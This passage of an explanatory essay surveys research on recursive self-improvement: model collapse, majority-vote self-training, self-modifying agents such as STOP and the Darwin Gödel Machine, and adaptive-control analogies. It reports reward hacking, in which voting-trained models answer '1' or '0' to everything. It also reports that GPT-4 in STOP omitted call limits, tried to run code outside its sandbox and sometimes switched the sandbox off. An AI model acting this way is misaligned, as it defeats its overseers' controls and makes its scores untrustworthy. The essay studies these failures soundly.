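On the main estimate, the loop would have to be about twice as strong to sustain itself. Naam's range of 5 to 10 times holds only if the lowest of METR's estimates is right or AI caused much less of the acceleration than METR thinks. His claim that there was no sign of acceleration also now looks wrong, at least for Anthropic, though he didn't have access to its unreleased models when he wrote it.

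Naam's broader conclusion, that the loop falls short of sustaining itself, could still be right. Every value in the table is below 1, but that doesn't support his conclusion. The values assume that the pace has settled, which already implies an R below 1. If the pace is still climbing, the true values could be higher, and METR's signs that some growth rates had recently risen further suggest this possibility. Naam calls for better data and says he could be wrong, because forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. The most useful new figure would be the pace over the next year, compared with the growth in staff and compute over the same period.

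## Models trained on their own outputs and judgements

A round of the loop inside an AI company takes months, and outsiders see little of it. University researchers can run a smaller, faster loop. A model produces text or answers, the researchers train it or a successor on this output, and the new model produces the next batch. Such loops often make the model worse, and their failures suggest what a larger loop would need to succeed.

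### Copies of copies

In the simplest version, the model is a bell curve. A researcher draws 100 numbers from a real source with a variance of 1 and fits a bell curve to them by maximum likelihood, choosing the mean and variance that make those numbers most probable. She then throws the numbers away, draws 100 new ones from the fitted curve, fits a second curve to these, and so on.

The fitted mean always lies a little closer to the sample than the true mean does, so the fitted variance averages only 99% of the variance of the curve that produced the sample. After n rounds the expected variance is 0.99ⁿ of the original, which is 37% after 100 rounds and 0.004% after 1,000. A few runs in which the variance happens to grow raise this average, so a typical run loses more variance, with a median of about 13% of the original left after 100 rounds.

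The center of the curve also drifts. After 100 rounds, its root-mean-square distance from the true mean is 0.8 times the original standard deviation. In this loop, the expected variance and the expected squared error of the mean always add up to the original variance, so the error grows as the variance shrinks.

Each fit is as good as 100 numbers allow, but its sampling error is carried into the next round as if it were part of the real source. Rare items are the most likely to be lost. If a fact appears in one text out of 1,000, a sample of 1,000 texts will miss it 37% of the time, and no later model can then recover it from its predecessors' output.

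Shumailov and colleagues made the problem widely known in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). Zenil (2026) writes in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in Large Language Models* that the team's mixtures of bell curves, language models and image generators all lost variety quickly, starting with the rarest parts of the original data. When the team kept a tenth of the original data in every round, their language model deteriorated much less.

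### Keeping the old data

In the bell-curve loop, each batch of data replaces the one before it. Gerstgrasser and colleagues pointed out in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that this is an odd assumption, since AI-written text usually joins the human text already on the internet without displacing it. They compared the two cases for linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of inputs. With d inputs, T training examples per round and noise of variance σ², replacing the data gives an error after n rounds, beyond the unavoidable noise, of

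σ²d/(T − d − 1) × n

If the researchers keep all the earlier data and add each new batch to it, the error is at most

σ²d/(T − d − 1) × π²/6

however many rounds they run. Since π²/6 is about 1.64, the accumulated errors never amount to even twice the error of the first round.

Both formulas can be derived from the error in the bell curve's mean. If each batch replaces the last, every round adds a new sampling error of the same size, so the squared error grows in proportion to n. If the researcher keeps everything, the nth batch is only 1/n of the data, so its sampling error moves the mean by 1/n as much and adds 1/n² as much to the squared error. The total never exceeds π²/6 times the first batch's contribution, because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6.

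The table gives the squared error of the mean as a multiple of its value after the first round, with the spread of the curve held fixed. It includes a third policy, in which a tenth of each new batch comes from the real source.

| Rounds | Old data replaced | A tenth fresh each round | All data kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 4.6 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.3 | 1.63 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 5.3 | 1.64 |

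By round 100, real data make up only 1% of what the researcher has kept, but the error has almost stopped growing. However, the hundredth model has to train on 100 times as much data as the first.

Bertrand and colleagues looked for a safe share of real data in *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models on their own Data* (2024). If researchers mix q synthetic examples with each real one, retraining is stable when

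q(1 + Lε/m) < 1/2

ε is the distance between the real data and the best description of them that the model could represent, while L and m describe the shape of the training objective near that description. Stable means that a model starting close enough to the best one will move towards it. For a model that could describe the data perfectly, ε is zero and the condition requires q to be below 1/2, so synthetic data must make up less than a third of the mix. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since the bell curve with a tenth of fresh data has nine synthetic examples for each real one and its error still levels off.

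These remedies stop the decline but produce no improvement, since no column of the table falls below its starting value. There is no reason to expect a model to get better at anything by imitating its own output. Improvement requires some way to separate its good outputs from its bad ones.

### Voting on the right answer

A model can sometimes recognise a good answer more reliably than it can produce one. *Mind the Gap* (Song et al., 2025) calls this difference the generation-verification gap. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar et al., 2025) defines it using two accuracies. Generation accuracy is how often a single answer from the model is right, and verification accuracy is how often the selected answer is right when the model produces several and a rule picks one. The gap is positive when verification accuracy is higher than generation accuracy.

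The simplest such rule is a majority vote. Suppose a model's most common answer is right on 60 of 100 questions, and on those 60 it gives the right answer half the time. On the other 40, it gives the right answer a tenth of the time. A single answer is then right 34% of the time, while a vote among many answers is right 60%.

Researchers can use this gap to train a model by rewarding every answer that agrees with the vote. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that such a reward drives the probability of the model's most common answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is right. In the example, accuracy rises from 34% to 60% and then levels off, because single answers are now as accurate as the vote. Learning also stops, because the training method compares each answer's reward with the average for the same question, and when all the answers agree, every reward equals the average.

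The average also hides a loss on the 40 hard questions, where the model used to give the right answer a tenth of the time and now never does. A better judge could have used those rare correct answers, but the vote has eliminated them.

In one experiment, Shafayat and colleagues trained a model on the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics contest without the answers. The model settled on a single answer to nearly every problem, its accuracy rose and stayed up, and the training signal faded away.

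### Perfect agreement on the wrong answer

The example treats each question separately, but a neural network uses the same weights for all of them. If it gives the same answer to every question, its answers always agree, and it gets the full majority-vote reward without doing any mathematics.

Shafayat and colleagues saw this happen when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Alibaba's small mathematical model, on DAPO, a set of 17,398 competition problems. Each training step used 16 problems and 32 answers to each. At first the model improved about as fast as one trained with the correct answers. Its accuracy on three other sets of contest problems peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at roughly twice its original level.

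Then the reward jumped and accuracy collapsed. By step 1,200 the model was producing incoherent text followed by the answer 1, whatever the question. It had seen each problem about once. The comparison model, trained with correct answers, was still improving.

AI researchers call this reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward without doing the task. It is also a runaway in the sense of a compounding error. Once a stock answer gets some of the votes, training makes it more common, so it gets more votes, until every answer is the same and the process saturates.

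*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter model that, by step 846 of training on science questions, had learned to answer 0. Asked how much sugar to dissolve in 100 grams of water to reach a given concentration, it correctly calculated 68.4 grams, then gave 0 as its final answer. It did the same with a question about a spinning wheel. In these two examples, training had damaged the model's final answers more than its ability to calculate them, so grading only the final answers would overstate how much ability it had lost.

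The collapse depends on both the model and the questions. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports sharp declines in three models on MATH, a set of easier problems, but Shafayat and colleagues found that a larger model was stable on the same set.

| Model | Training questions | Result of majority-vote training | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | DAPO | Peak at 400–600 steps, then collapse | Shafayat and colleagues |
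| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH | As good as training with answers; collapse after more than two passes | Shafayat and colleagues |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | DAPO | Collapse | Shafayat and colleagues |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | MATH | Stable | Shafayat and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, Qwen3-8B-Base | MATH | Sharp decline | *Co-rewarding* |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Science | Answers 0 in both published examples | *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* |

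Every model in the table belongs to Alibaba's Qwen family, so other models might behave differently. The early gains are also hard to interpret. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026), a paper on when votes can replace verification, cites evidence that gains in this kind of training can come from spurious rewards or from test questions that leaked into the model's earlier training. It describes as unsettled the question of when training without correct answers works.

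### How researchers prevent the collapse

Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies. The simplest was to stop training before the collapse. They set aside 1% of DAPO, about 170 problems, used the correct answers to track the model's accuracy on them, and stopped when that accuracy peaked. At that point, accuracy on the other tests was also close to its best. This small amount of outside information was enough to avoid the collapse, but it could not make the model keep improving.

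Shafayat and colleagues also trained a model on only the easiest third of the DAPO problems. It did not collapse over three passes through them and did about as well as a model trained on all of DAPO with the correct answers. It soon earned about 90% of the maximum reward, so it had little to gain from giving a stock answer. They acknowledge that it might still collapse with longer training.

The most informative remedy was to take the votes from the original model and never update them. Training became stable and worked about as well as with updated votes. If the loop had been amplifying itself, the votes should have improved along with the model, and updating them should have helped. The gain seems instead to have come from a single round, in which the model learned to consistently give the answers that had won the original model's votes.

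*Co-rewarding* instead uses rephrased versions of the questions, which kept the accuracy of the votes stable in all three of its models. The rephrasing makes a collapse harder to reach but doesn't remove the incentive for one, since a model that answers 0 to everything would also answer 0 to the rephrased questions.

### Equations for a closing gap

Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, describe the whole course of such training with a pair of equations. Let S be the model's average uncertainty about a single answer, and V its uncertainty about the answer it selects after scoring several of its own. Lower values are better. In its simplest form, their model is

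dS/dt = −c_S(S − V)

dV/dt = −c_V(S − V)

The gap S − V drives both kinds of improvement, and the constants c_S and c_V set how quickly each responds. Subtracting one equation from the other shows that the gap shrinks exponentially at the rate c_S − c_V. Both uncertainties therefore approach a limit, and the solver's limit is

S∞ = V₀ − c_V(S₀ − V₀)/(c_S − c_V)

where S₀ and V₀ are the starting values. Suppose S starts at 1.0 and V at 0.8, with c_S = 0.5 and c_V = 0.1 per pass through the data. The gap halves every 1.7 passes, and both values settle at 0.75. If c_V were zero, the solver could at best match the verifier it started with. It ends slightly below 0.8 because the verifier also improved a little on the way.

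Whether such a loop runs away depends on which constant is larger. Sun and colleagues assume that c_S exceeds c_V, meaning that answers improve faster than the judgement of answers. If the two were equal, the gap would never close, and if c_V were larger, the gap would grow exponentially, at least until the uncertainties approached zero. The assumption does not follow from the equations, and the evidence for it is experimental. Uncertainty followed the predicted exponential curves on several models, and on one small model, Phi-4-mini, the gap shrank at a rate roughly proportional to the size of the gap.

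A more serious problem is that these experiments measure uncertainty, which Sun and colleagues treat as a stand-in for ability. Low uncertainty often accompanies high ability, but a model that always answers 1 with complete confidence also has zero uncertainty. By this measure, the collapsed models in the table would look the most successful.

The equations also allow for outside help, such as a limited number of judgements from a stronger model. Sun and colleagues predicted that the amount of help would matter but its timing would not, and their experiments supported this. A company with a small budget for human checking could then spend it at any stage. Relying on this would be risky in majority-vote training, where a check is worth much more just before a collapse than long after it.

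### Loss of variety and self-confirmation in 2026

Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, survey 1,250 papers on self-improving systems, three quarters of them from 2026. They rank the signals these systems learn from, from formal verifiers, such as programs that check proofs, down to a model's unaided opinion of its own work. They find that the higher a signal ranks, the stronger the improvement researchers have demonstrated with it. They attribute model collapse, loss of diversity and self-confirming loops to weak signals. In a self-confirming loop, a system's judge approves whatever the system already tends to produce.

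In one study in the survey, nine language models revised literary translations in seven language pairs. The revisions improved fluency much more than faithfulness to the original. They also pulled each translation towards the revising model's style, regardless of the draft's actual errors. A judge that rewarded fluency would have scored this loss of variety as steady improvement.

Chen and colleagues also report that researchers have largely given up on purely internal criticism. An influential earlier study had found that language models mostly cannot correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and that trying sometimes makes it worse. Almost every new system in the survey therefore bases its criticism on something external, such as running the code or looking up a source. The survey is more a description of what researchers are working on than a measurement, because most of its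 papers are only months old and a single person corrected the automatic classification.

### Zenil's limit on closed loops

Hector Zenil, a computer scientist at King's College London, argues more generally that a model cannot keep improving and will eventually degenerate if it learns more and more from its own output and less and less from anything outside it.

In Zenil's model, a share α of the training data comes from outside and the rest comes from the current model. Each new model imitates this mixture as closely as it can. If α stays above some fixed positive minimum and the model can represent any distribution, successive models converge to the true distribution. If α is zero, sampling errors reduce the variety of the models' outputs, as they do for the bell curve. Zenil argues that the same decline follows if α merely approaches zero.

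Zenil also argues from the data-processing inequality, a theorem in information theory that processing data cannot add information about their source. A model trained only on its predecessor's output can therefore contain no more information about the real world than the predecessor did. He concludes that intelligence cannot grow in a closed loop.

The proofs make two restrictive assumptions: that training is pure imitation, with nothing that selects good outputs over bad ones, and that the model-generated data comes only from the model's latest version. Gerstgrasser's result shows how much the second assumption matters. When researchers keep all the earlier data, the share of real data falls towards zero as 1/n, but the error stays bounded. A later version of Zenil's paper narrows the claim and uses a condition on the cumulative amount of outside signal.

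The argument from information theory also applies only to what a system can know about the world, not to what it can do with that knowledge. The rules of chess contain all the information needed to play perfectly, but a program that knows them can still improve enormously by working out their consequences. In one of Zenil's own experiments, a small neural network was given 16 bits of a sequence that a simple program had produced, and it predicted the next 64 with 54% accuracy. A method that searched for short programs matching the same 16 bits, and averaged their predictions, reached 75% by using computation better, without any extra data.

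Another of his experiments supports the claim more directly. It used 48 hidden rules from a collection of 11,250 rules that each generate a sequence of bits. A program saw the first eight bits of a sequence, chose a rule that fitted them, and then received one more bit in each of 14 rounds.

| Source of each new bit | Final accuracy | Rule found | Average rounds needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program's own prediction | 54% | 2% | 14.7 |
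| The true sequence, at a random position | 99% | 88% | 7.3 |
| The true sequence, where the program was least certain | 100% | 100% | 5.0 |

The averages count a failure as 15 rounds. All three versions agreed perfectly with the evidence they had accepted, so checking their internal consistency would not have revealed that the first was learning nothing. That result was almost certain in advance. If the 11,250 rules were spread evenly over all possible openings, about 44 would fit any eight bits, and a program can't tell which of the 44 is right by consulting its own guess. Well-chosen yes-or-no answers could identify the right one in five or six rounds, close to what the last version needed.

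Zenil applies his limit to forecasts of a singularity because, he argues, they usually describe AI that needs less and less human or external input. But an AI can learn from the world without people. In Anthropic's code-speed test, for example, neither the timing nor the correctness checks depend on Claude's opinion. Zenil himself counts simulators, experiments and external verifiers as outside signal and says his theorems do not cover systems that use them. His limit therefore applies to a model that learns only from its own outputs, not to a fully automated laboratory that runs real tests.

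### Checkers that the model cannot persuade

The clearest example of an outside signal is a proof checker, a program that accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from fixed rules. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of proving each theorem in a set on any given attempt. A majority vote would almost never pick out a correct proof. With 100 attempts per theorem, a checker would find at least one correct proof for about 63% of the theorems. Researchers can train the model on those proofs, then use the improved version to try the unproved theorems again.

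A theorem-proving model that generates all its own training data can still improve for many rounds. It stops improving when the remaining theorems are so hard that every attempt fails, because the proof checker can only select from what the model produces. Giving the model easier versions of those theorems may let it improve again.

Most checkers are less reliable than this, and the kind of mistakes they make matters more than how many they make. For example, a model might get 1% of problems right, and its checker might accept every right answer and 2% of wrong ones. After each round, researchers train the model to match the mix of right and wrong answers that the checker accepted.

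| Round | Correct answers, if mistakes are random | Correct answers, if the same wrong answers always pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 34% | 34% |
| 2 | 96% | 34% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 34% |

Random grading mistakes do little harm, because a wrong answer that passes once will probably fail the next time. Systematic mistakes stop progress after one round, because by then the model produces only answers that pass, and two thirds of them are wrong. If the model can also discover new wrong answers that pass, accuracy may fall.

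A model that judges its own work is likely to make systematic mistakes, because the judge and the author have the same misconceptions. Zenil raises the same objection to learned judges in general. He doubts that a perfect verifier exists for open-ended work in language or science, and expects that a model will exploit any simple substitute. Chen and colleagues add that someone must choose what is worth testing before anything can be verified. People still set the direction in that part of AI research, and no proof checker is available for it.

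Outside tests also limit how short a round can be. A proof checker or test suite may finish in seconds, so agents that rewrite their own code can go through many rounds in a day, but testing a new pretraining method still takes months.

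## Programs, optimisers and controllers that modify themselves

A proof checker can determine whether a model's answer is right and, in principle, whether a program should change its own code.

### The Gödel machine

In *Gödel Machines* (2003), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a program that may rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. It starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its own code and a utility function, the score it has to maximise. A component called the proof searcher works through possible proofs until it finds a rewrite for which

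expected utility of switching now > expected utility of continuing to search

The right-hand side includes any better rewrites the search might still find. A successful proof therefore shows both that the rewrite is an improvement and that waiting for a better one isn't worthwhile. For this reason, *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity* (2007) calls each rewrite globally optimal. The proof searcher is part of the code, so a rewrite can even destroy it, as Schmidhuber noted in *2006* (2007). The machine might then never improve again.

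If its axioms are true, a Gödel machine never makes a change that is harmful in expectation, but it may never change at all. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, argue that in practice most changes to an AI system cannot be proved beneficial. For example, nobody has axioms from which to prove whether a tool for running tests will help a coding agent. The tool's effect depends on how the underlying model was trained, and a tool designed for one setup may confuse the agent in another.

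The 2007 paper claims that if the machine can find no provably useful rewrite, humans will not find one either. This is true only if the humans also require proof. Engineers and the self-modifying agents of the 2020s adopt changes because they did well in tests. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) dates the first feasible versions of Schmidhuber's idea to the arrival of powerful language-model agents, but these versions do not require proof, so they cannot guarantee that a rewrite will be useful.

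### Optimisers that train themselves

An optimiser is the procedure that adjusts a neural network's weights during training. Most researchers use a hand-designed one, such as Adam. A learned optimiser is a neural network that does the same job, so its own weights also need training. *Tasks, stability, architecture, and compute* (2020) used a finished learned optimiser to train new ones from scratch, much as a compiler can compile its own source code. But the finished one had been trained with a hand-designed optimiser.

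In *Training Learned Optimizers with Randomly Initialized Learned Optimizers*, Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021) trained learned optimisers without any hand-designed optimiser. They started with ten learned optimisers with random weights and used them to train one another. About every three hours, they compared two of the optimisers on 100 tasks and kept the weights of the better one, along with the optimiser that had been training it. The run lasted ten days on a cluster with 500,000 processor cores.

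At first the optimisers diverged or learned slowly, as expected when random networks train each other. After several days they matched Adam with a single learning rate for all tasks. Training then sped up, and by the end they beat Adam even with its learning rate tuned for each task. Metz and colleagues attribute the acceleration to positive feedback, since a better optimiser is better at training optimisers.

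The results don't show where the gains would level off. They must do so eventually, because the score measures performance on a given set of tasks and no optimiser can do better than train every model perfectly. The final comparison used the same kinds of task the optimisers had trained on, so it doesn't show how they would perform on new kinds.

The size of the feedback is uncertain too. Ordinary training can start slowly and then speed up, and choosing the better of two optimisers every three hours would produce some progress by itself. A second run with fixed optimisers doing the training would have separated these effects, but the paper reports only one run.

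### The Self-Taught Optimizer

*Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues, 2023) applied the same idea to code. Its starting program, the improver, takes a piece of code and a way of scoring it, prompts a language model for better versions, and returns the one with the highest score. The improver is itself code, so the researchers ran it on its own code. They scored each improver by how well it improved solutions to a separate problem, working out a hidden rule from examples, some of which were mislabelled.

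The average score rose over the first few rounds with GPT-4 but fell with two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. GPT-3.5 had started slightly ahead of GPT-4, at 65% against 61%, so the starting scores did not predict which model would improve. Only 12% of GPT-3.5's 25 runs improved by 3% or more.

A self-improvement loop can damage its own improver. GPT-3.5 proposed an improver that has a small probability of replacing random pieces of text in each line of code. If each line has a 99% chance of surviving, a ten-line solution survives intact about 90% of the time, but a 60-line improver survives only about 55% of the time. A change that does little harm to short solutions can therefore do serious harm when the improver works on itself. In other cases, the loop selected an improver that returned the code it received unchanged, which ended all progress.

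Even the loop that improved passed on some faults. For the sake of "simplification", GPT-4 often left out the limits on how many times a program could call the model. When the researchers did not enforce these limits separately, programs that ignored them scored higher, so the loop selected those programs. In a separate test of 10,000 attempted improvements, 0.42% of GPT-4's programs tried to run code outside the sandbox, the restricted environment meant to contain them. Adding a warning didn't lower this rate.

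Zelikman and colleagues did not consider the system full RSI because the language model never changed. Their experiment is now mainly of historical interest, but the different results between the models still show that the same loop can improve or decay depending on whether the model inside it usually makes good changes.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

STOP kept only one improver at a time, so a bad change could spoil everything after it. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive of all its working agents. It began with a simple coding agent made up of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files.

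In each iteration, the software picks an agent from the archive, favouring those with high scores and few working offspring. A second model reads the log of a task the agent failed and suggests an improvement. The agent then writes the improvement into its own code. If the new version can still edit code, it joins the archive.

The table gives the best scores after 80 iterations on parts of two tests. SWE-bench consists of real faults in open-source software, and Polyglot consists of programming exercises in several languages.

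| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20% | 14% |
| Full system | 50% | 38% |
| Starting agent makes every change | 39% | 28% |
| Always modifies the best agent | 39.7% | 30% |
| No archive | 23% | 14% |

On SWE-bench, the score rose by 19 points when the starting agent made every change. Letting improved agents make the changes added another 11 points, so about a third of the total gain came from the recursion. The archive of earlier agents mattered more than the recursion. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored worse than their own parents, and a system that always built on its best agent would have abandoned both.

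A full SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, while a run without an archive or without self-improvement cost about $10,000. All versions had the same number of iterations, but some of the 11 points may reflect the extra spending. Some may also be due to chance, since the difference has a standard error of about 5 points if both scores come from 200 tasks. The full system's Polyglot result is repeatable, with three runs averaging 40.7% and a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

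More direct evidence suggests that the agents got better at changing themselves. In the full system, 51% of new agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the starting agent made every change. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the agents would have kept improving in a longer run.

### Successors in 2025 and 2026

An agent that does well on tests does not necessarily produce good descendants. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, introduced later in 2025, therefore chooses which agents to modify by how well all their descendants perform, as *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) explains. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) cites a theorem that, under certain assumptions, knowing the true value of this performance measure would be enough to simulate a Gödel machine. In practice, the program can only estimate this value from existing descendants.

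*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents more evidence before each change. An agent can compare its own attempts at two tasks, or its attempt at one task with that of an agent from another line. Using a small open model from Alibaba, the system made 24 changes in about 40 hours on eight H100 chips. Its score on 60 Polyglot tasks rose from 50.8% to 93.2%, while the Huxley machine reached 77.9% with the same number of tests and changes.

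On 60 SWE-bench tasks, the new system's score rose from 68.3% to 78.3%. The Huxley machine reached 73.3%, which is three fewer tasks solved. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they had the budget for only a few independent runs. The larger Polyglot gain is more convincing, but a score of 93% leaves so little room for improvement that the test could hardly show whether another 24 changes would have helped as much.

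These systems still use a fixed procedure to decide what an agent should work on next. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made that procedure part of the code the agent can edit. On Polyglot, scores on the training tasks rose from 14% to 34%, which was no better than with a fixed procedure. The change made more difference on tasks where skill does not help an agent rewrite code, such as predicting which papers a conference would accept. Hyperagents reached 71% on that task, compared with 59% for a Darwin machine that the researchers had adapted by hand, but the difference was not statistically significant.

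The most informative experiment tested the improvement procedure itself. The researchers froze procedures that had evolved on two tasks and applied them to a third, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. After 50 iterations, the best agents these procedures produced scored 63%. The original procedure's best agents, whose answers were in the wrong format at the start, scored 0%. Transferring only the improvement procedure gave 62%, and transferring only the task-solving code gave 10%. The hyperagents had therefore become better at producing improvements, which a compounding loop requires.

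But the advantage did not keep growing. When the researchers ran 200 iterations and let the procedure continue to change, hyperagents with the head start reached 64% and those without it reached 61%, a difference that could be due to chance. The 64% was only one point above the 63% reached after 50 iterations. A human-designed grader scored 67%, so higher scores were possible. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues write that their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

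### A better program around the same model

All these agents improved the program around a language model and left the model itself unchanged. How much such a program helps depends on the model. The Darwin machine's best SWE-bench agent raised the score of a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 19% to 59.5%. Its best Polyglot agent, which had evolved with a different model, raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score only from 35.6% to 36.8%.

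A good program can remain useful when a company gets a better model. Liu and colleagues put the stronger model DeepSeek-V4-Pro into the program that had evolved with the small model, and the combination scored 96.9% on the full Polyglot test. But the loop did not produce the stronger model. Zhang, Hu and colleagues suggest that agents could rewrite the code that trains their own model, but they left this out because training is expensive.

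The tests stayed fixed as well. Chen and colleagues distinguish bounded self-refinement, which improves a system against a fixed outside test, from open-ended RSI, which also changes the criteria or machinery of improvement. Nearly all the papers in their survey study the bounded kind. Hyperagents are partly open-ended, but they cannot change how the researchers score them.

The experiments so far are consistent with Ord's expectation that an agent redesigning its own harness will make some progress without taking off.

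### A controller that raises its own gain

One hyperagent kept notes on its attempts to predict which papers a conference would accept. An early version was too harsh and accepted 25% of the papers, and a later one accepted 53%. Two versions after that, the agent accepted 94%, and its accuracy had fallen from 61% to 52%. In its notes, the agent attributed this to an overcorrection.

Overcorrection is a familiar problem in adaptive control, the engineering of controllers that adjust themselves while they run. Engineers have built such controllers since the 1950s. A controller measures an error and applies a correction in proportion to it. The ratio of correction to error is called the gain, and an adaptive controller adjusts this gain as it operates.

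Let x be the true error, y the measured error and k the gain, with time in seconds. Suppose that

dx/dt = x − ky

dk/dt = cy²

Without control, the error grows exponentially. The second equation raises the gain as long as there is any measured error. With a perfect sensor, y equals x. If c is 1, and x starts at 1 and k at 0, the error grows until k passes 1, after which the error shrinks. As the error approaches zero, the gain stops rising, and k settles at 1 + √2, or about 2.4.

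Now suppose the sensor has rapid noise with a typical size of 0.1. The controller still keeps the true error small, but y² averages about 0.01. Positive and negative noise can't cancel because the equation squares y, so k rises by about 0.01 every second for as long as the controller runs.

The growing gain does no harm in the equations, but real controllers respond with some delay. If each push takes a tenth of a second to act, the system becomes unstable when the gain k exceeds about 15, because the push arrives after the error has changed direction. The gain would reach that level after about 20 minutes, and the controller would seem to work well until then.

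Up to that point, the gain drifts at a steady rate. Beyond it, the gain runs away, because larger oscillations raise the gain faster and a higher gain makes the oscillations grow faster. The delay prevents them from becoming infinite in finite time, as it does in Ord's and Burtsev's models. In a real machine, the motors would reach their maximum force or something would break.

Engineers can stop the drift by adding a leak, which constantly pulls the gain back towards zero:

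dk/dt = cy² − sk

Noise alone now holds k at 0.01/s, so the result depends on the leak rate s.

| Leak rate s | Final gain | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No limit | Unstable after about 20 minutes |
| 0.0005 | Heads for 20 | Unstable after about 40 minutes |
| 0.001 | 10 | Stable |
| 0.02 | 1 | Stable, with a lasting error of about 0.1 |

A leak always gives k a finite limit while the noise stays the same, but that limit may be too high. If the leak is too strong, k decays below the gain the controller needs unless the error persists. Choosing a good strength for the leak requires some knowledge of the noise and the delay.

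### Stability proofs and parts left out of the model

By 1980, engineers had proved that several kinds of adaptive controller were stable. The proofs assumed that the designer knew the general form of the system and that nothing disturbed it. In the early 1980s, Charles Rohrs, Lena Valavani, Michael Athans and Gunter Stein showed that these controllers could become unstable when the assumptions were slightly wrong.

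One simulation took a controller designed for a very simple system and added a fast-reacting part that the design had ignored. The simple system is stable however strong the corrective feedback, but with the added part, a fixed feedback gain above about 17 makes the output swing ever more widely, at about 2.6 cycles a second. A small, steady disturbance near that frequency caused the controller's gains to drift until the system became unstable. An operator's command containing that frequency could also destabilise it.

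Other engineers objected that these signals were unusually unfavourable. Commands that vary enough at lower frequencies give the controller better information and can keep its gains from drifting. The examples therefore showed that a controller proved stable for a model of a machine may be unstable on the machine itself, though not that adaptive control usually fails. Similarly, a Gödel machine whose axioms left out some property of its hardware could correctly prove that a rewrite was useful and still damage itself.

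### The X-15 accident

On 15 November 1967, an X-15 rocket plane broke up over California, killing its pilot, Michael Adams. Its control system, the MH-96, adjusted its own gains by raising a gain until it detected a slight oscillation in the controls, then lowering it. The method had worked on many earlier flights of the same aircraft.

During the climb, an electrical disturbance interfered with the controls. The aircraft later drifted off its heading, and Adams appears to have misread a display and steered further off course. The X-15 went into a spin at about five times the speed of sound, then came out of it into a steep dive, where the control system began to oscillate. As the air thickened, the control surfaces became more effective, so the gain needed to fall quickly but stayed too high. The growing forces tore the aircraft apart.

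The adaptive controller's contribution to the accident is disputed. The official investigation attributed the initial loss of control to distraction, the misread display and possibly vertigo, with the electrical fault adding to the pilot's workload. It attributed the break-up to the MH-96. On this account, the controller may have removed the last chance of surviving an accident it did not start, though it is uncertain whether Adams would otherwise have recovered from the dive.

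Zachary Dydek, Anuradha Annaswamy and Eugene Lavretsky simulated the aircraft in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (2010) and argued that a more modern adaptive controller could have kept it stable. If so, the fault lay in one method of adjusting the gain rather than in adaptation itself. The gain was suitable for thin air and did not fall fast enough when conditions changed, so the accident also differs from cases in which noise slowly pushes a gain upwards.

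### Remedies and their counterparts in machine learning

The leak is almost the same as weight decay, which shrinks every weight in a neural network slightly at each training step. Companies that train language models by reinforcement learning often use a related penalty that pulls the model towards an earlier version of itself instead of towards zero. As with the controller, too strong a pull prevents the model from learning what it needs.

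Engineers can also set a fixed limit on the gain, for example by never letting k exceed 12. Some machine-learning methods limit the size of the weights in the same way, while others limit how far a model can move in one update. Limiting each update slows a drift but doesn't stop it. A limit also has to be somewhere the system cannot edit. In STOP, the instruction to keep the sandbox on was in the code that GPT-4 was rewriting, and GPT-4 sometimes turned the sandbox off.

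A controller with a dead zone ignores any error too small to distinguish from noise. Self-modifying agents need something similar, because choosing the highest of many noisy scores, like squaring noise, turns random errors into an upward bias. Suppose 41 agents, about as many as joined the Darwin machine's archive, all have a true success rate of 20%. If each takes a test of 60 tasks and chance affects every task independently, the best will score about 31%, even though none has improved.

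Zhang, Hu and colleagues partly guarded against lucky scores by testing agents on 140 more SWE-bench tasks if they scored over 40% on the first 60 and ranked among the top two. They chose the 40% threshold after looking at the noise in early runs. The rise from 20% to 50% is too large for such luck to explain, but luck could explain a rise of 5 points on 60 tasks.

A dead zone also discards small but real improvements. Halving the noise requires four times as many tasks, and a single test of 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350. If a loop's gains keep shrinking, the tests needed to distinguish them from luck will eventually be too expensive to run.

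## Comparisons with physics and where they fail

Some runaways predicted by equations in physics never happen, while others do. A classical equation for an electron's motion allows it to accelerate without limit when no outside force acts on it, which no real electron does. A nuclear chain reaction can multiply neutrons until a reactor melts down or a bomb explodes. It isn't obvious whether a runaway in a model of RSI is more like the electron's or the chain reaction's.

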